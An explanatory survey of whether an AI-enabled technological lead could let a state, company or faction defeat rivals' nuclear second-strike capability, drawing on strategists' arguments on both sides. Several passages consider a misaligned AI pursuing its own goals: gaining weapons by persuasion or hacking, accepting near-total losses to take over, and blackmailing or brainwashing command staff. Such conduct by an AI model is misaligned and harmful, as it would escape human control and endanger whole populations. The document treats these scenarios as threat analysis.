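# Could a Technological Lead Let One Group Outpace Nuclear-Armed Rivals?

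## What nuclear deterrence rests on and what outpacing it would require

Nuclear deterrence means dissuading an attack by threatening nuclear retaliation. It lets a weaker state hold off a stronger one, as long as enough of the weaker state's weapons would survive an attack. Rapid progress in artificial intelligence (AI) has led strategists and AI researchers to ask how long that condition will hold. A group with a very large technological lead might be able to find and disable a rival's nuclear forces, or stop its missiles in flight. The group could then coerce countries whose nuclear weapons now make them too dangerous to coerce. The attempt might also start a nuclear war.

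### The second strike

Nuclear deterrence rests on the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack, which strategists call a second-strike capability. If an enemy can destroy all of a state's nuclear weapons by attacking first, those weapons deter very little. When two rivals can each devastate the other in retaliation, they live under mutual assured destruction (MAD). Donald Brennan of the Hudson Institute, a critic of the policy, created the acronym by adding "mutual" to the American government's phrase "assured destruction", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

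In his 1967 speech *Mutual Deterrence*, US Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara defined assured destruction as a highly reliable ability to inflict "unacceptable damage" on any aggressor, even after a surprise first strike. The ability had to exist, and a potential attacker had to believe in it and in the will to use it. He defined "first-strike capability" narrowly, as the ability to eliminate the other side's retaliatory forces, not just to shoot first. In current usage, a counterforce strike targets an enemy's nuclear forces rather than its cities. A disarming first strike, sometimes called a "splendid first strike", is a counterforce strike that leaves the enemy unable to inflict unacceptable damage in return.

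A state can own nuclear weapons and still be unable to launch a second strike. In a *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, McNamara expected the US Navy to sink China's one missile submarine during the 40 to 45 days it would have needed to reach American waters.

Nuclear states usually protect their weapons by basing them in several different ways. The United States has missiles in hardened silos, missiles on submarines, and bombers. Russia and China also put missiles on trucks, while Britain relies on submarines alone. Each arrangement has its own weakness. Silos are in known locations, but destroying one takes an accurate and powerful warhead. Submarines and trucks would not survive a hit, so they depend on staying hidden. Bombers can leave their bases on warning but must then get through air defences. To disarm a country that uses several of these systems,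 an attacker would have to defeat all of them on the same day.

Surviving weapons are also useless if nobody can order their launch or if they cannot reach their targets. RAND's *Objectives of the United States Military Posture*, a memorandum looking ahead to the 1960s, warned that neither hardened nor mobile missiles would guarantee retaliation by themselves, because decision centres also had to survive and the weapons had to penetrate the enemy's defences. The people, sensors and communications through which leaders order and carry out a launch are now called nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), or nuclear command and control for short.

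In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, listed three ways to defeat a second strike: destroying the whole arsenal, disabling the command network so that no order gets through, or building missile defences good enough that retaliation is no longer much of a threat.

### How much damage is unacceptable?

In the 1960s, US officials decided that deterrence required forces that could destroy half of the Soviet Union's industry and 20 to 25 percent of its population, even after a Soviet attack. The State Department's *Editorial Note* takes this from the account of Alain Enthoven and Wayne Smith, who worked in the Pentagon's Systems Analysis Office at the time. The office calculated that 100 delivered one-megaton warheads would kill about 37 million people, 15 percent of the population, and destroy 59 percent of industrial capacity. With 200 warheads,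 the figures rose to 21 and 72 percent. Beyond that, each further warhead added less and less damage for its cost.

These percentages gave McNamara a limit on the size of the nuclear force, but they never measured what would deter Moscow. He had started with a higher standard, 25 to 30 percent of the population and two-thirds of industry, and later lowered it (Arms Control Wonk, 2011). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In the Shadow of MAD* describes the assumptions behind the criterion as arbitrary. McNamara kept asking his staff how large the force should be allowed to grow. The Air Force wanted at least 2,400 Minuteman missiles, and he settled on 1,000.

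The margin was still enormous. McNamara said in 1967 that American alert forces alone carried more than 2,200 weapons, and that delivering 400 of them would destroy over a third of the Soviet Union's population and half of its industry. By those figures, a Soviet first strike would have had to eliminate more than four-fifths of the alert weapons to reduce the retaliation to fewer than 400.

The criterion does not establish how far below its threshold an attacker would need to go, since a government might well refuse to lose even one large city to dominate a rival. The RAND memorandum raised the possibility that Soviet leaders who expected an attack might strike first and accept 10 million Soviet deaths if they judged that waiting would lead to far more. Whether a loss is "unacceptable" therefore depends on what the attacker believes the alternative to be, and fear can change that judgment.

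### The arsenals in 2026

*Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), a running tally by the Federation of American Scientists, estimates that the world had about 12,187 nuclear warheads at the beginning of 2026. About 9,745 of these were in military stockpiles, and the rest were retired and awaiting dismantlement.

| State | Military stockpile | Total with retired warheads | Forces and readiness |
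|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 5,420 | Silos, road-mobile launchers, submarines, bombers |
| United States | 3,700 | 5,042 | Silos, submarines, bombers |
| China | 620 | 620 | Silos, road-mobile launchers, submarines; most warheads in storage |
| France | 290 | 370 | Submarines and aircraft |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 225 | Submarines only |
| India | 190 | 190 | Nearly all warheads in storage, apart from their missiles |
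| Pakistan | 170 | 170 | Warheads in central storage |
| Israel | 90 | 90 | Does not acknowledge having weapons |
| North Korea | 60 | 60 | Enough material for at least 30 more |

All of these figures are estimates, and those for the smaller and more secretive states are rough. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook, estimates that 4,012 warheads were deployed with missiles and aircraft and that 2,100 to 2,200 of those were on high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American. China's arsenal is growing faster than any other country's, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), although even 1,000 Chinese warheads in 2030 would be only about a quarter of the current Russian or American stockpile.

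No treaty now limits the American and Russian nuclear arsenals, the two largest. According to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026), New START, which the two countries' presidents signed in 2010, allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, at most 700 deployed missiles and bombers to carry them, and up to 18 inspections a year. It expired on 5 February 2026, and AP reported that neither country faced any cap for the first time in more than half a century. Vladimir Putin had offered to observe the limits for another year, but Donald Trump said in a January interview quoted by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) that "if it expires, it expires". In November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping jointly declared in Shenzhen that nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration'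 from unprecedented summit* (2026) noted that they announced no arms-control talks and set no timetable.

Now that the treaty has expired, a state that fears losing its second-strike capability can add warheads without breaching treaty limits. An attacker trying to outpace deterrence would have to account for every weapon, and it can no longer rely on the treaty's inspections and declarations, although the pandemic and the war in Ukraine had disrupted much of this work well before 2026.

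### Being ahead of a rival and being able to disarm it

Sam Winter-Levy, a Carnegie Endowment fellow who gave the 80,000 Hours interview with Lalwani, puts the American economy at about 15 times the size of Russia's. American conventional forces are also far superior. But American leverage over Russia remains limited, because Moscow can always raise the risk of nuclear war over matters it cares about enough. Following the Cold War theorists Thomas Schelling and Robert Jervis, Winter-Levy said such contests depend more on the balance of nerves than on the balance of power.

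That protection does not rule out conventional attacks. In May 2025 India attacked Pakistani air and missile bases that probably had nuclear-related roles, SIPRI reported, and both governments then took steps to avoid escalation. Nuclear weapons make conquering a country or overthrowing its government more damaging than an attacker would accept. Wealth and better technology change this only if they provide a way to destroy, paralyse or intercept the rival's nuclear forces.

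The argument that AI could provide such a means relies on three further terms. Superintelligence is AI that is much better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, including weapons research and intelligence analysis. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems speed up their own improvement by improving AI research. Nobody has shown that one will happen, but the idea is no longer purely speculative. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) cites a July 2026 warning from leading technologists that they could be close to automating AI research.

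The third term is decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals completely. The philosopher Nick Bostrom first defined it explicitly in 2014. *Decisive strategic advantage*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, adds that the advantage is relative to its time, since a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might achieve little today. The entry also says that domination may be much harder to achieve than a threat of destruction. For example, an attacker that ruins a rival but loses its own cities an hour later has not achieved domination.

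### Three requirements

Outpacing a nuclear power requires a technological lead, a working way to disarm the rival that is ready before it adapts, and a willingness to accept the remaining risk.

The group needs a technological lead, meaning AI, or inventions made with AI, that rivals cannot quickly match, copy or steal. It also needs to know that it has this lead, which may be difficult. According to an essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point, British and American weather aircraft detected the first Soviet atomic test by catching radioactive particles on paper filters, but some senior officials in Washington still doubted the result. No comparable instrument exists for detecting a rival's progress towards superintelligence.

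**The leader needs working systems before the rival can adapt.** A design for a better submarine detector is not enough to disarm a rival. Someone has to build the sensors, put them in the right oceans, test them and connect them to weapons, all while the rival looks for countermeasures. *Recommended FY67 71 SRF*, an American force-planning document of the 1960s, warned that accurate multiple-warhead missiles combined with a reasonable missile defence could threaten the US capacity for assured destruction if the Soviet Union fielded both. It considered this technically feasible for the Soviet Union over the following ten years, which left the United States time to change its forces. An intelligence explosion might cut the leader's development time from years to months. Much of the disagreement is about whether construction and testing would speed up as much as invention, and whether the rival's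 simpler countermeasures, such as decoys or extra warheads, would take even longer to field.

Even a very reliable first strike could leave a rival with some nuclear weapons. If the rival has 300 launchers and the attacker has an independent 99 percent chance of destroying each one, three survive on average, and the chance that none survives is 0.99^300, or about 5 percent. At 99.9 percent per launcher, the chance of destroying them all is still only about 74 percent. These numbers are illustrative, and real failures would not be independent, since one wrong assumption about decoys could spare dozens of launchers at once. Missile defences or an attack on command networks might stop some of the surviving weapons. But nobody can rehearse the whole operation against a real enemy, so the attacker would have to act on a prediction. Lalwani asked whether an American president would believe an AI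 system that reported complete certainty about where all of China's nuclear weapons were.

A nuclear-armed state, an alliance, a private company or a faction might try to outpace nuclear-armed rivals. A nuclear-armed state already has missiles, satellites and intelligence services, but it would have to field new systems before rivals respond and risk losing its own cities if those systems failed. An alliance has more money and more territory for sensors, but it also has more governments that can leak the plan or refuse the risk. A company could gain the lead first, because private companies do much of the leading work in AI, a contrast with the Manhattan Project that the Modern War Institute essay stresses. But it would own no missiles or interceptors and would have to build them in view of its host government. A faction, meaning a small circle of officials or executives who control the most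 capable AI, would need either the cooperation of many people who had not agreed to the risk or machines that could replace them.

The last candidate is an AI system pursuing its own goals, which could happen if its developers failed to make its aims match theirs. Such a system might start with the technological lead but no physical resources, so it would have to acquire weapons and factories through persuasion, hacking or robots. Retaliation might also deter it less, because the threat to destroy cities works on leaders who care about the people in them. An AI system might care only about the power stations and computers it runs on, though a nuclear war could destroy those too.

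In a 2009 online exchange, one participant argued that mutual destruction restrains anyone who is not both crazy and stupid. Another objected that the United States did bomb Japan, and that the first power to develop each new weapon of this kind will not be restrained by mutual destruction. Someone then added an exception: if the new technology cannot stop intercontinental missiles and nuclear explosions, the older weapons still restrain both sides. This exception matters more now than it would have in 1945, because whoever first builds superintelligence will face rivals who already have nuclear weapons. When the United States held its brief nuclear monopoly, no enemy had an older weapon that could devastate American cities.

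Some analysts think a large enough lead would overcome even nuclear weapons, because superintelligence could find, disable or intercept them faster than their owners could respond. Others expect deterrence to hold, because the harm from a handful of surviving warheads would far outweigh the gains from attacking. More pessimistic analysts think governments afraid of losing their deterrent would resort to sabotage or force, causing a war before anyone won the race. Some also fear that greater intelligence would spread destructive power so widely and quickly that nobody, including the leader, could contain it.

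## The view that a large enough lead could overcome a nuclear deterrent

In his 2014 book, Bostrom asked whether the first project to build a superintelligence would gain a decisive strategic advantage over everyone else. The answer depends on the length of the takeoff, the period in which an AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, explains why in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*. In a fast takeoff lasting hours or weeks, a project that starts slightly ahead can finish before its competitors begin and gain technologies that would otherwise be decades or centuries away. In a slow takeoff lasting months or years, several projects may advance together, so any one of them is less likely to gain a decisive advantage. Pimpale thinks current AI systems point to a slow takeoff because they need lengthy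 training.

Bostrom thought the winner might form a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. He also distinguished between having a decisive advantage and being willing to use it, a distinction that matters a great deal when the rivals have nuclear weapons.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied the idea directly to nuclear forces in 2024, in *The free world must prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. His model is the Gulf War, in which Iraq had the fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. An American-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed that army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people, and Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so that a lead of one to three years could be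 as decisive as the coalition's. At a century of progress per decade, a lead of two or three years would roughly equal the coalition's 20 to 30.

Aschenbrenner argues that such a lead would let its holder destroy a rival's nuclear forces before they could retaliate. Better sensors would find submarines and mobile launchers, tiny drones would sabotage weapons from inside the rival's territory, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. He also says that "a lead of mere months could be decisive", but that would require progress much faster than a century's worth per decade, a rate at which a six-month lead amounts to only five years of technology. He argues that a rapid intelligence explosion could give the leader substantially superhuman AI while its rival was still near the human level. Those first systems might then shut down the rival's military by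 hacking it, before the leader had built much new hardware.

The Gulf War is a better guide to tank battles than to nuclear war, because the coalition could lose 31 tanks and still win easily. Aschenbrenner also points to Iran's attack on Israel with 300 missiles, "99%" of which Israel and its allies intercepted. If the remaining three had carried nuclear warheads, Israel could have lost three cities. Anyone who holds this view therefore has to account for the few weapons that might get past the defenses.

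### Subnuclear dominance and strategic monopoly

A leader could become far stronger than its rivals without overcoming their nuclear deterrent. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang distinguished "subnuclear dominance" from a "strategic monopoly". A state with subnuclear dominance would outmatch its rivals in any conflict short of nuclear war, but their nuclear weapons would still protect them from conquest. Under a strategic monopoly, it would have overcome those weapons too. Hendrycks and his co-authors compare a country that alone had superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs.

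*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) collects examples of the weapons that writers on this subject have in mind. Drone swarms and "fog-of-war machines", which would make battlefield information untrustworthy, could give the leading group subnuclear dominance. A strategic monopoly would require something like a defence against weapons of mass destruction, or a cyberattack that completely disabled a rival's ability to retaliate.

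Much of the evidence for a decisive AI advantage concerns conventional superiority rather than the ability to overcome a nuclear deterrent. Better drones and faster planning would widen the American conventional lead over Russia, but they would leave Russia's nuclear threat in place unless they also helped to find, disable or intercept its weapons.

### The speed argument

New weapons have threatened second-strike capabilities before. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that these capabilities survived because of deterrence theory, luck and, above all, the slow pace of progress. Intercontinental missiles, missiles with several warheads and thermonuclear bombs all made attacks more destructive, but each change was limited and gradual enough for the other side to protect its retaliatory forces. American planners who worried in the 1960s about accurate Soviet multiple-warhead missiles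 thought they had about ten years to adjust.

The essay then presents a hypothetical case in which the United States acquired a complete force of intercontinental missiles in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers and had no nuclear submarines in service. American missiles could have hit the bombers' airfields with far less warning than an air raid, and few other Soviet weapons would have posed a threat. Washington would have been strongly tempted to strike before the Soviets diversified their forces. Moscow would also have had reason to attack first, before the Americans used their advantage.

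A superintelligence could create this situation again, and the jump might be larger. Its owner would use it to automate military research and would end up years, decades or even centuries ahead. The rival would then have to design and build new submarines, launchers or decoys with human engineers and existing factories. If the leader fields its new systems before the rival notices and counters them, the rival loses its second-strike capability and has no time to restore it. AI might also produce several dangerous systems at once, whereas Cold War governments could usually deal with one at a time.

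The United States once had an opportunity of this kind and did not take it, even though it knew its advantage would soon disappear. From the late 1940s to the mid-1950s, Pimpale notes, only the United States had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them. Some senior officers wanted a preventive war before that changed, but the idea never got past a strategy exercise. Eisenhower objected that "there just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets."

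### Combining partial measures

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that a direct attack is unlikely to destroy a great power's nuclear weapons. It says an attacker probably couldn't permanently cut the command network, which has too many backups, or build a missile defence that could stop a full arsenal. But it argues that these measures could plausibly work in combination.

Disrupting the command network for a few minutes or hours would give the attacker more time to hunt for launchers, so the attacker would not have to hit every target at once. Missile defences would then have to stop only the weapons that survived and received a launch order. If only a handful were launched, the defences might be able to stop them, even if they could not stop hundreds.

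The earlier example of 300 launchers shows how much this could matter. Suppose that each launcher carries one missile with one warhead, that a first strike destroys 99 percent of the launchers, that command disruption stops half of the survivors from firing, and that missile defence intercepts 90 percent of whatever flies. The expected number of missiles that get through is:

300 × 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.15

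If every outcome is independent, the three measures together give about an 86 percent chance that no missile gets through, compared with 5 percent for the first strike alone. Command disruption alone would leave 150 missiles, and missile defence alone would let 30 through. If the first strike destroys only 95 percent of the launchers and the other two measures work as well as before, the chance that no missile gets through falls to about 47 percent.

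As in the earlier example, the figures are illustrative and real failures would be linked. A good decoy, for instance, could waste interceptors as well as warheads. If the rival detects the attack and launches before the attacker's warheads arrive, most of its missiles escape the first strike, and the attacker's missile defence has to deal with far more than a few survivors.

### Pimpale's version without superintelligence

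A leader might not need superintelligence to overcome a nuclear deterrent. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that AI could make a disarming strike feasible by making known technologies much cheaper. He lists six things an attacker must do together: prevent the rival from launching on warning, destroy its submarines, destroy its mobile launchers, destroy its silos, intercept the surviving missiles and overcome the political taboo against using nuclear weapons. In his view, these have always been physically possible but too expensive to do together at the necessary scale.

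He explains the change through the cost-exchange ratio, the amount a defender must spend to offset each dollar the attacker spends. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, the attacker has the advantage. If AI cut the interceptor's cost to $100,000 while the rival's missile still cost $1 million, the advantage would shift to the defender. A state that struck first could then afford to defend itself against the rival's remaining arsenal.

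Pimpale expects AI-assisted research and development to cut the cost of military hardware by about a factor of ten by the mid-2030s. His evidence comes from the accounts of two space-launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development make up 28 to 48 percent of their spending, and administration and sales another 21 to 22 percent. Much of this is office work that AI might automate. But even if AI eliminated both categories, 31 to 51 percent of the companies' costs would remain, only a two- to threefold reduction. To reach a factor of ten, AI would also have to make manufacturing and components much cheaper. Pimpale thinks components could get cheaper because much of their price covers design and testing, and he expects larger savings in defence work, where paperwork and security clearances raise costs.

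In his longer paper, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale considers a surprise strike in peacetime the most feasible version of the attack, because most of a country's nuclear weapons are then in known places. Mobile launchers sit in their garrisons, and only a few submarines are at sea. The attacker would have to find those submarines and hit everything else before the rival's leaders could order a launch. Pimpale still expects some weapons to survive, and he says missile defence makes the plan viable.

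Preparation can make surprise harder, because a country that builds a huge missile defence gives its rivals a good reason to move their launchers out of garrisons and send more submarines to sea. Pimpale discusses whether the leading country might hide its preparations, for instance by disguising orbiting weapons as a space data centre, but a single spy could expose the plan. The country could instead build openly and hope that its rival gives in without a war, but this would give the rival time to work on countermeasures.

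Pimpale estimates that the leader would need two to five years to break out once it had a sufficient AI lead. He puts the current American lead over China at about seven months. The leader would therefore have to extend its lead considerably, or count on its AI to keep improving its weapons faster than the rival could adapt. He thinks the AI could do this, since the country with the stronger AI could develop a response to each new countermeasure faster.

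### Different verdicts for different rivals

Pimpale thinks only the United States and China could attempt such a strike. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* examines which nuclear powers an American lead would threaten.

The essay concludes that the United States probably could not overcome China's nuclear deterrent, even if it develops advanced AI first. China has fewer warheads than Russia and a less developed mix of forces, but it has its own AI industry. It could use AI to automate its factories, protect its leaders from manipulation and develop new weapons. China would only have to keep Washington unsure that a first strike would work, without matching every American system, and then use the time to make its forces harder to destroy. That would create more uncertainty and give China more time.

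Russia has about seven times as many warheads in its stockpile as China, but the essay considers it more vulnerable in the long run because it has almost no ability to compete in AI. Russia's weapons would eventually become obsolete unless another country supplied it with chips and advanced models. The essay considers economic decline and political collapse, as happened in the Soviet Union, a more likely end than a sudden American strike.

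On this view, the smaller nuclear powers are the easiest to overcome. They have fewer weapons for an attacker to destroy or intercept, and most depend more on outsiders. North Korea, for example, relies on China for coal and food.

On this account, a country's ability to build and use AI matters more in the long run than the number of warheads it has today. However, the ranking treats each country as if it had no allies. Britain and France are NATO members, and Pimpale points out that an attacker might have to disarm several allies at once. A small arsenal can also be hard to find, and an attacker that missed the one British submarine on patrol would still face retaliation.

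The two authors differ over China mainly because they assume leads of different sizes. Pimpale assumes that one superpower is well ahead of the other in the 2030s and asks what the leading power could build. According to the essay, the United States would probably not get that far ahead of a country with a serious AI industry of its own.

### A high level of capability is not the same as a large gap

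*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that a superintelligence that could easily defeat today's militaries might have no decisive advantage over a rival whose own AI was almost as good. People who expect such an advantage seem to assume that at some capability level, an AI can dominate anyone with a weaker one, even one just a level below. But progress may be more continuous than that. An AI at level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29.

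Kokotajlo (2019) paraphrases and then disputes a similar objection. On that view, AI will progress like the Industrial Revolution, with many projects improving together and sharing technology through trade and theft. If one project began to pull ahead, the others could form a coalition against it.

The best reply is that a lead measured in months can become a much larger lead in capability when progress speeds up. If two countries follow the same path six months apart and capability doubles once a year, the leader is always about 1.4 times as capable as its rival. If the doubling time falls to one month, the same six-month lead makes it 64 times as capable. The gap in capability grows even if the follower makes no mistakes and stays exactly six months behind.

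Amadori and colleagues describe a stronger version, in which AI does most of the research that produces better AI. The country with the best system then improves fastest, so its lead in months also grows. In *Superintelligence 7*, a 2014 session of the reading group KatjaGrace hosted on Bostrom's book, the AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed that very fast changes in capability would lead to a decisive advantage, especially if they surprised most of the world. Without such changes, he saw little reason to think AI would be exceptional.

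This answers the objection only if progress stays fast for long enough. A factor of 64 in some measure of AI capability does not mean a factor of 64 in submarine detection, and the leader still has to build and deploy the detectors. If progress slows before the leader finishes, the follower reaches a similar level six months later and the gap shrinks. The follower might also catch up sooner by stealing the leader's model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that AI companies can soon prevent theft by a determined state.

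### What has to be true

The argument that a leader could outpace a nuclear power assumes that it can get far enough ahead of its rivals and stay there. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* treats the possibility of an AI that could provide such a lead as a separate thesis that needs its own defence, because people who want to win the race often take it for granted. The leader must also keep control of its AI. According to Amadori and colleagues, this is the assumption that separates people who expect the winner to dominate from people who expect superintelligence to escape human control and destroy or disempower humanity. Both groups may agree about how powerful the technology will be.

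The leading group must then turn AI research into working military equipment before the rival can respond. Pimpale accepts that physical experiments will limit the speed-up and cites Amdahl's law, under which the slow parts of a process limit the benefit of accelerating the rest. Suppose a third of a weapons programme consists of tests that AI cannot shorten. If AI makes everything else ten times faster, the whole programme goes only two and a half times as fast, and no further acceleration of the other work could make it more than three times as fast.

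The rival must also fail to stop the leader in the meantime. It might expand its arsenal, sabotage the leader's AI projects or attack its data centres. Pimpale thinks such interference would work only if it came before the leader had trained sufficiently capable systems. That gives a worried government a reason to act while still unsure how far ahead the leader is.

Finally, the leader must be willing to take the risk that remains. Pimpale includes this willingness in his definition of a decisive strategic advantage, so a weapon that its owner would never use does not count. The size of the lead needed therefore depends on who holds it. One participant in the reading group, drawing on Bostrom's point about risk aversion, doubted that the United States would have accepted a 50 percent chance of destruction for a 50 percent chance of world hegemony. An AI that was not averse to risk might have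 accepted those odds. A commenter on *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* suggested that an AI could even accept the loss of 99 percent of its own side if the surviving 1 percent could rebuild from backups and take over without opposition. The essay's author replied that such an AI would be willing to attack with a much smaller lead than a democracy that wanted to protect its cities would need.

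## The view that nuclear deterrence would hold

Lalwani and Winter-Levy doubt that better AI would allow one great power to disarm another, as they argued in *Foreign Affairs* and then at greater length in their interview with 80,000 Hours. They say AI will probably make hidden weapons easier to find, but an attacker has to find all of them at the same moment while their owner works to prevent it.

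The political scientist James Fearon goes further, arguing in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that even superintelligence is unlikely to free a country from the threat of nuclear retaliation. Goldstein and Salib (2025) are less certain. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, they consider what would happen if only one country had artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. They think nuclear arsenals might resist it, partly because the weapons are primitive. The first bombs contained no computers, and nobody can directly hack a weapon that isn't connected to a network, although the systems that transmit launch orders may be more exposed.

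Like Winter-Levy, Fearon thinks that wealth and technology count for less against a nuclear power. He compares a nuclear confrontation to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, but it can make such bids, and it still could if AI made the American economy ten times larger.

### The need for near-certainty

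An attacker has to be almost certain of success because a few surviving weapons can do so much damage. Winter-Levy notes that a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. An attacker could destroy every silo, truck and bomber and still lose its largest cities to one submarine it had missed. In the earlier example of 300 launchers, some would usually survive even if the attacker had a 99 percent chance of destroying each one.

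Strategists disagree about how much of a rival's nuclear arsenal a strike must destroy to be worthwhile. According to Winter-Levy, most academic theorists think that destroying 90 percent of Russia's or China's weapons would achieve nothing worthwhile. Based on the estimates for 2026, about 440 Russian warheads or 60 Chinese ones would remain. The US government has long preferred an approach called damage limitation, which treats losing two cities as very different from losing 20. Its supporters think that a partly successful strike would be worth something, and that a rival who expected one would take American threats more seriously.

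Damage limitation weakens the argument that deterrence would hold mainly in a crisis. In peacetime, a president who attacked and lost two cities would gain nothing in return. But leaders who expect an attack may accept losses they would otherwise refuse, a possibility the RAND memorandum raised about Soviet leaders. Fearon also thinks a premeditated attack is unlikely and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears the other will strike first.

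Faster AI progress would not make warheads less destructive, so the argument applies whether AI improves over decades or over months. Very fast progress might change what leaders are willing to risk, because a government that expected to fall hopelessly behind could see waiting as dangerous too. Winter-Levy expects the fear of retaliation to weigh more heavily, because governments know what nuclear war looks like but not how bad it would be to live with a rival that had won the AI race.

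### A strike that nobody can rehearse

A disarming strike also has to work the first time, because nobody can practise it on the real target. Winter-Levy says that cyberattacks on command networks have the same problem. An attacker that tested its malware on the real network might appear to be starting a war. It would have to test on a model of the network instead, and the model's accuracy would depend on how much the attacker knew about the network's design, which is closely guarded.

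Fearon doubts that AI could solve this by making better predictions. A disarming strike would depend on thousands of steps involving sensors, missiles, software and people, and it would happen only once. An air traffic system is also very complicated, but it runs every day and its operators can learn from its failures. AI could simulate a strike, but nobody would have real results to check the simulation against, so it would be very hard to tell a good estimate of the chance of success from a badly misleading one.

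The attacker could still test some of the parts. If an AI system predicted where a mobile launcher would be each day, the attacker could sometimes check the predictions with spies or satellite photographs, and several years of correct predictions would be good reason to trust the system. But the launcher's crew would probably behave differently in a crisis, when the predictions mattered most. If AI progress were very fast, the attacker would have a better system but perhaps only a few months to check it.

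The lack of testing also deters only leaders who take it seriously. Horowitz (2026), a former Pentagon official, warns in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* about automation bias, the tendency to trust machines too much. Horowitz thinks this is most likely while a technology is new and people expect more of it than it can do. Militaries might then believe that AI had given them a surveillance advantage and take more chances in a crisis, and an overconfident president could order a strike that was bound to fail.

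### Rivals that see the threat coming

Nuclear states would try to protect their weapons as AI improved. Lalwani says the owners of mobile launchers could cover roads with netting, build decoys and, in a crisis, attack the satellites used to find them. Winter-Levy adds that they could drive the launchers faster. Netting and faster driving do not require advanced AI, so a state that had fallen behind could still use them. Fearon passes on the suggestion that, if AI made the oceans transparent, the United States, Russia and China could move missile submarines to Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where enemy submarine hunters couldn't reach them.

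Governments do not always adapt in time. Winter-Levy cites research by Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green on the Cold War at sea. The Soviet Union had every reason to protect its submarines, but Long and Green think it was slow to make them quieter and to change how it used them, which gave the US Navy an advantage in tracking them at times between the 1960s and the 1980s. The advantage never came close to a disarming capability.

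Whether deterrence would hold depends most on how fast AI improves. If progress is slow, rivals have years to build decoys and change their routines. If the leader gains its advantage before they adapt, the rivals pass through what Winter-Levy calls a window of vulnerability. He and Lalwani concede that very fast progress could open such windows. Lalwani says it "could really change the calculus", and she wants governments to take the possibility seriously even if they think it unlikely.

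Winter-Levy also concedes that a rival might not notice the danger. New ocean sensors or a huge missile defence would be easy to see, but the leader might instead use AI to analyse the satellite images and intercepted signals it already collects. This could make the leader much better at finding launchers, and the rival might go on using hiding places that were no longer safe.

He still expects delays on the attacker's side. Even if the technology changed overnight, the armed forces would have to test it, rewrite their plans and persuade political leaders to act. But these delays help the rival only if it uses the time. Its own bureaucracy may be just as slow, and it won't start work on a danger it hasn't noticed.

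### Using AI to hide

AI can also help a nuclear-armed state hide its weapons. Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, makes this argument in his 2023 book, *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*. To find a launcher, an attacker combines satellite images, radio signals and other data into one picture, a task called sensor fusion. The state can use its own AI to work out which decoys, false signals and movements would do most to spoil that picture. The state can also interfere with the data the attacker's AI learns from. Winter-Levy gives an example from missile defence, in which a country adds misleading disturbances to its missile tests because it expects foreigners to watch them.

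Fearon reports that Geist also makes a stronger claim, that the sensor fusion needed for a disarming strike may be computationally intractable. This means that the work grows so quickly with the size of the problem that no realistic computer could finish it. For instance, if each of 40 vehicles could be either a launcher or a decoy, there are about a trillion possible combinations, and each extra vehicle doubles the number. Winter-Levy mentions the argument but doesn't know whether he would go that far. His caution is reasonable because an attacker may not need a perfect solution. It could judge each vehicle separately, get help from a spy or just attack all 40.

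Some forms of concealment don't require AI. Fearon imagines a general who chooses between plans of attack by tossing a coin in private. An AI system could not predict the choice before the order went out, because it would lack the necessary information. If launcher crews picked their next hiding place in the same way, an attacker would have to see them move to find them.

With slow progress, both sides would have similar AI, and the hider would have the easier job because it only has to keep the attacker unsure. With very fast progress, the attacker might search with much better AI than the hider used to design its decoys. Randomizing by coin toss would still work, and large numbers of cheap decoys might too. The people who run the system would be harder to protect. Fearon considers an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the staff of a command network, or even a country's leaders, and admits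 he has no answer to it.

### The dangers of adapting

Some ways of protecting a second strike make an accidental war more likely. For example, a state might cut its radio traffic to give an enemy fewer signals to intercept, but its leaders would then have less contact with their own forces. Faster launchers have more accidents. Winter-Levy says this kind of competition would also be expensive and make rivals more hostile and distrustful.

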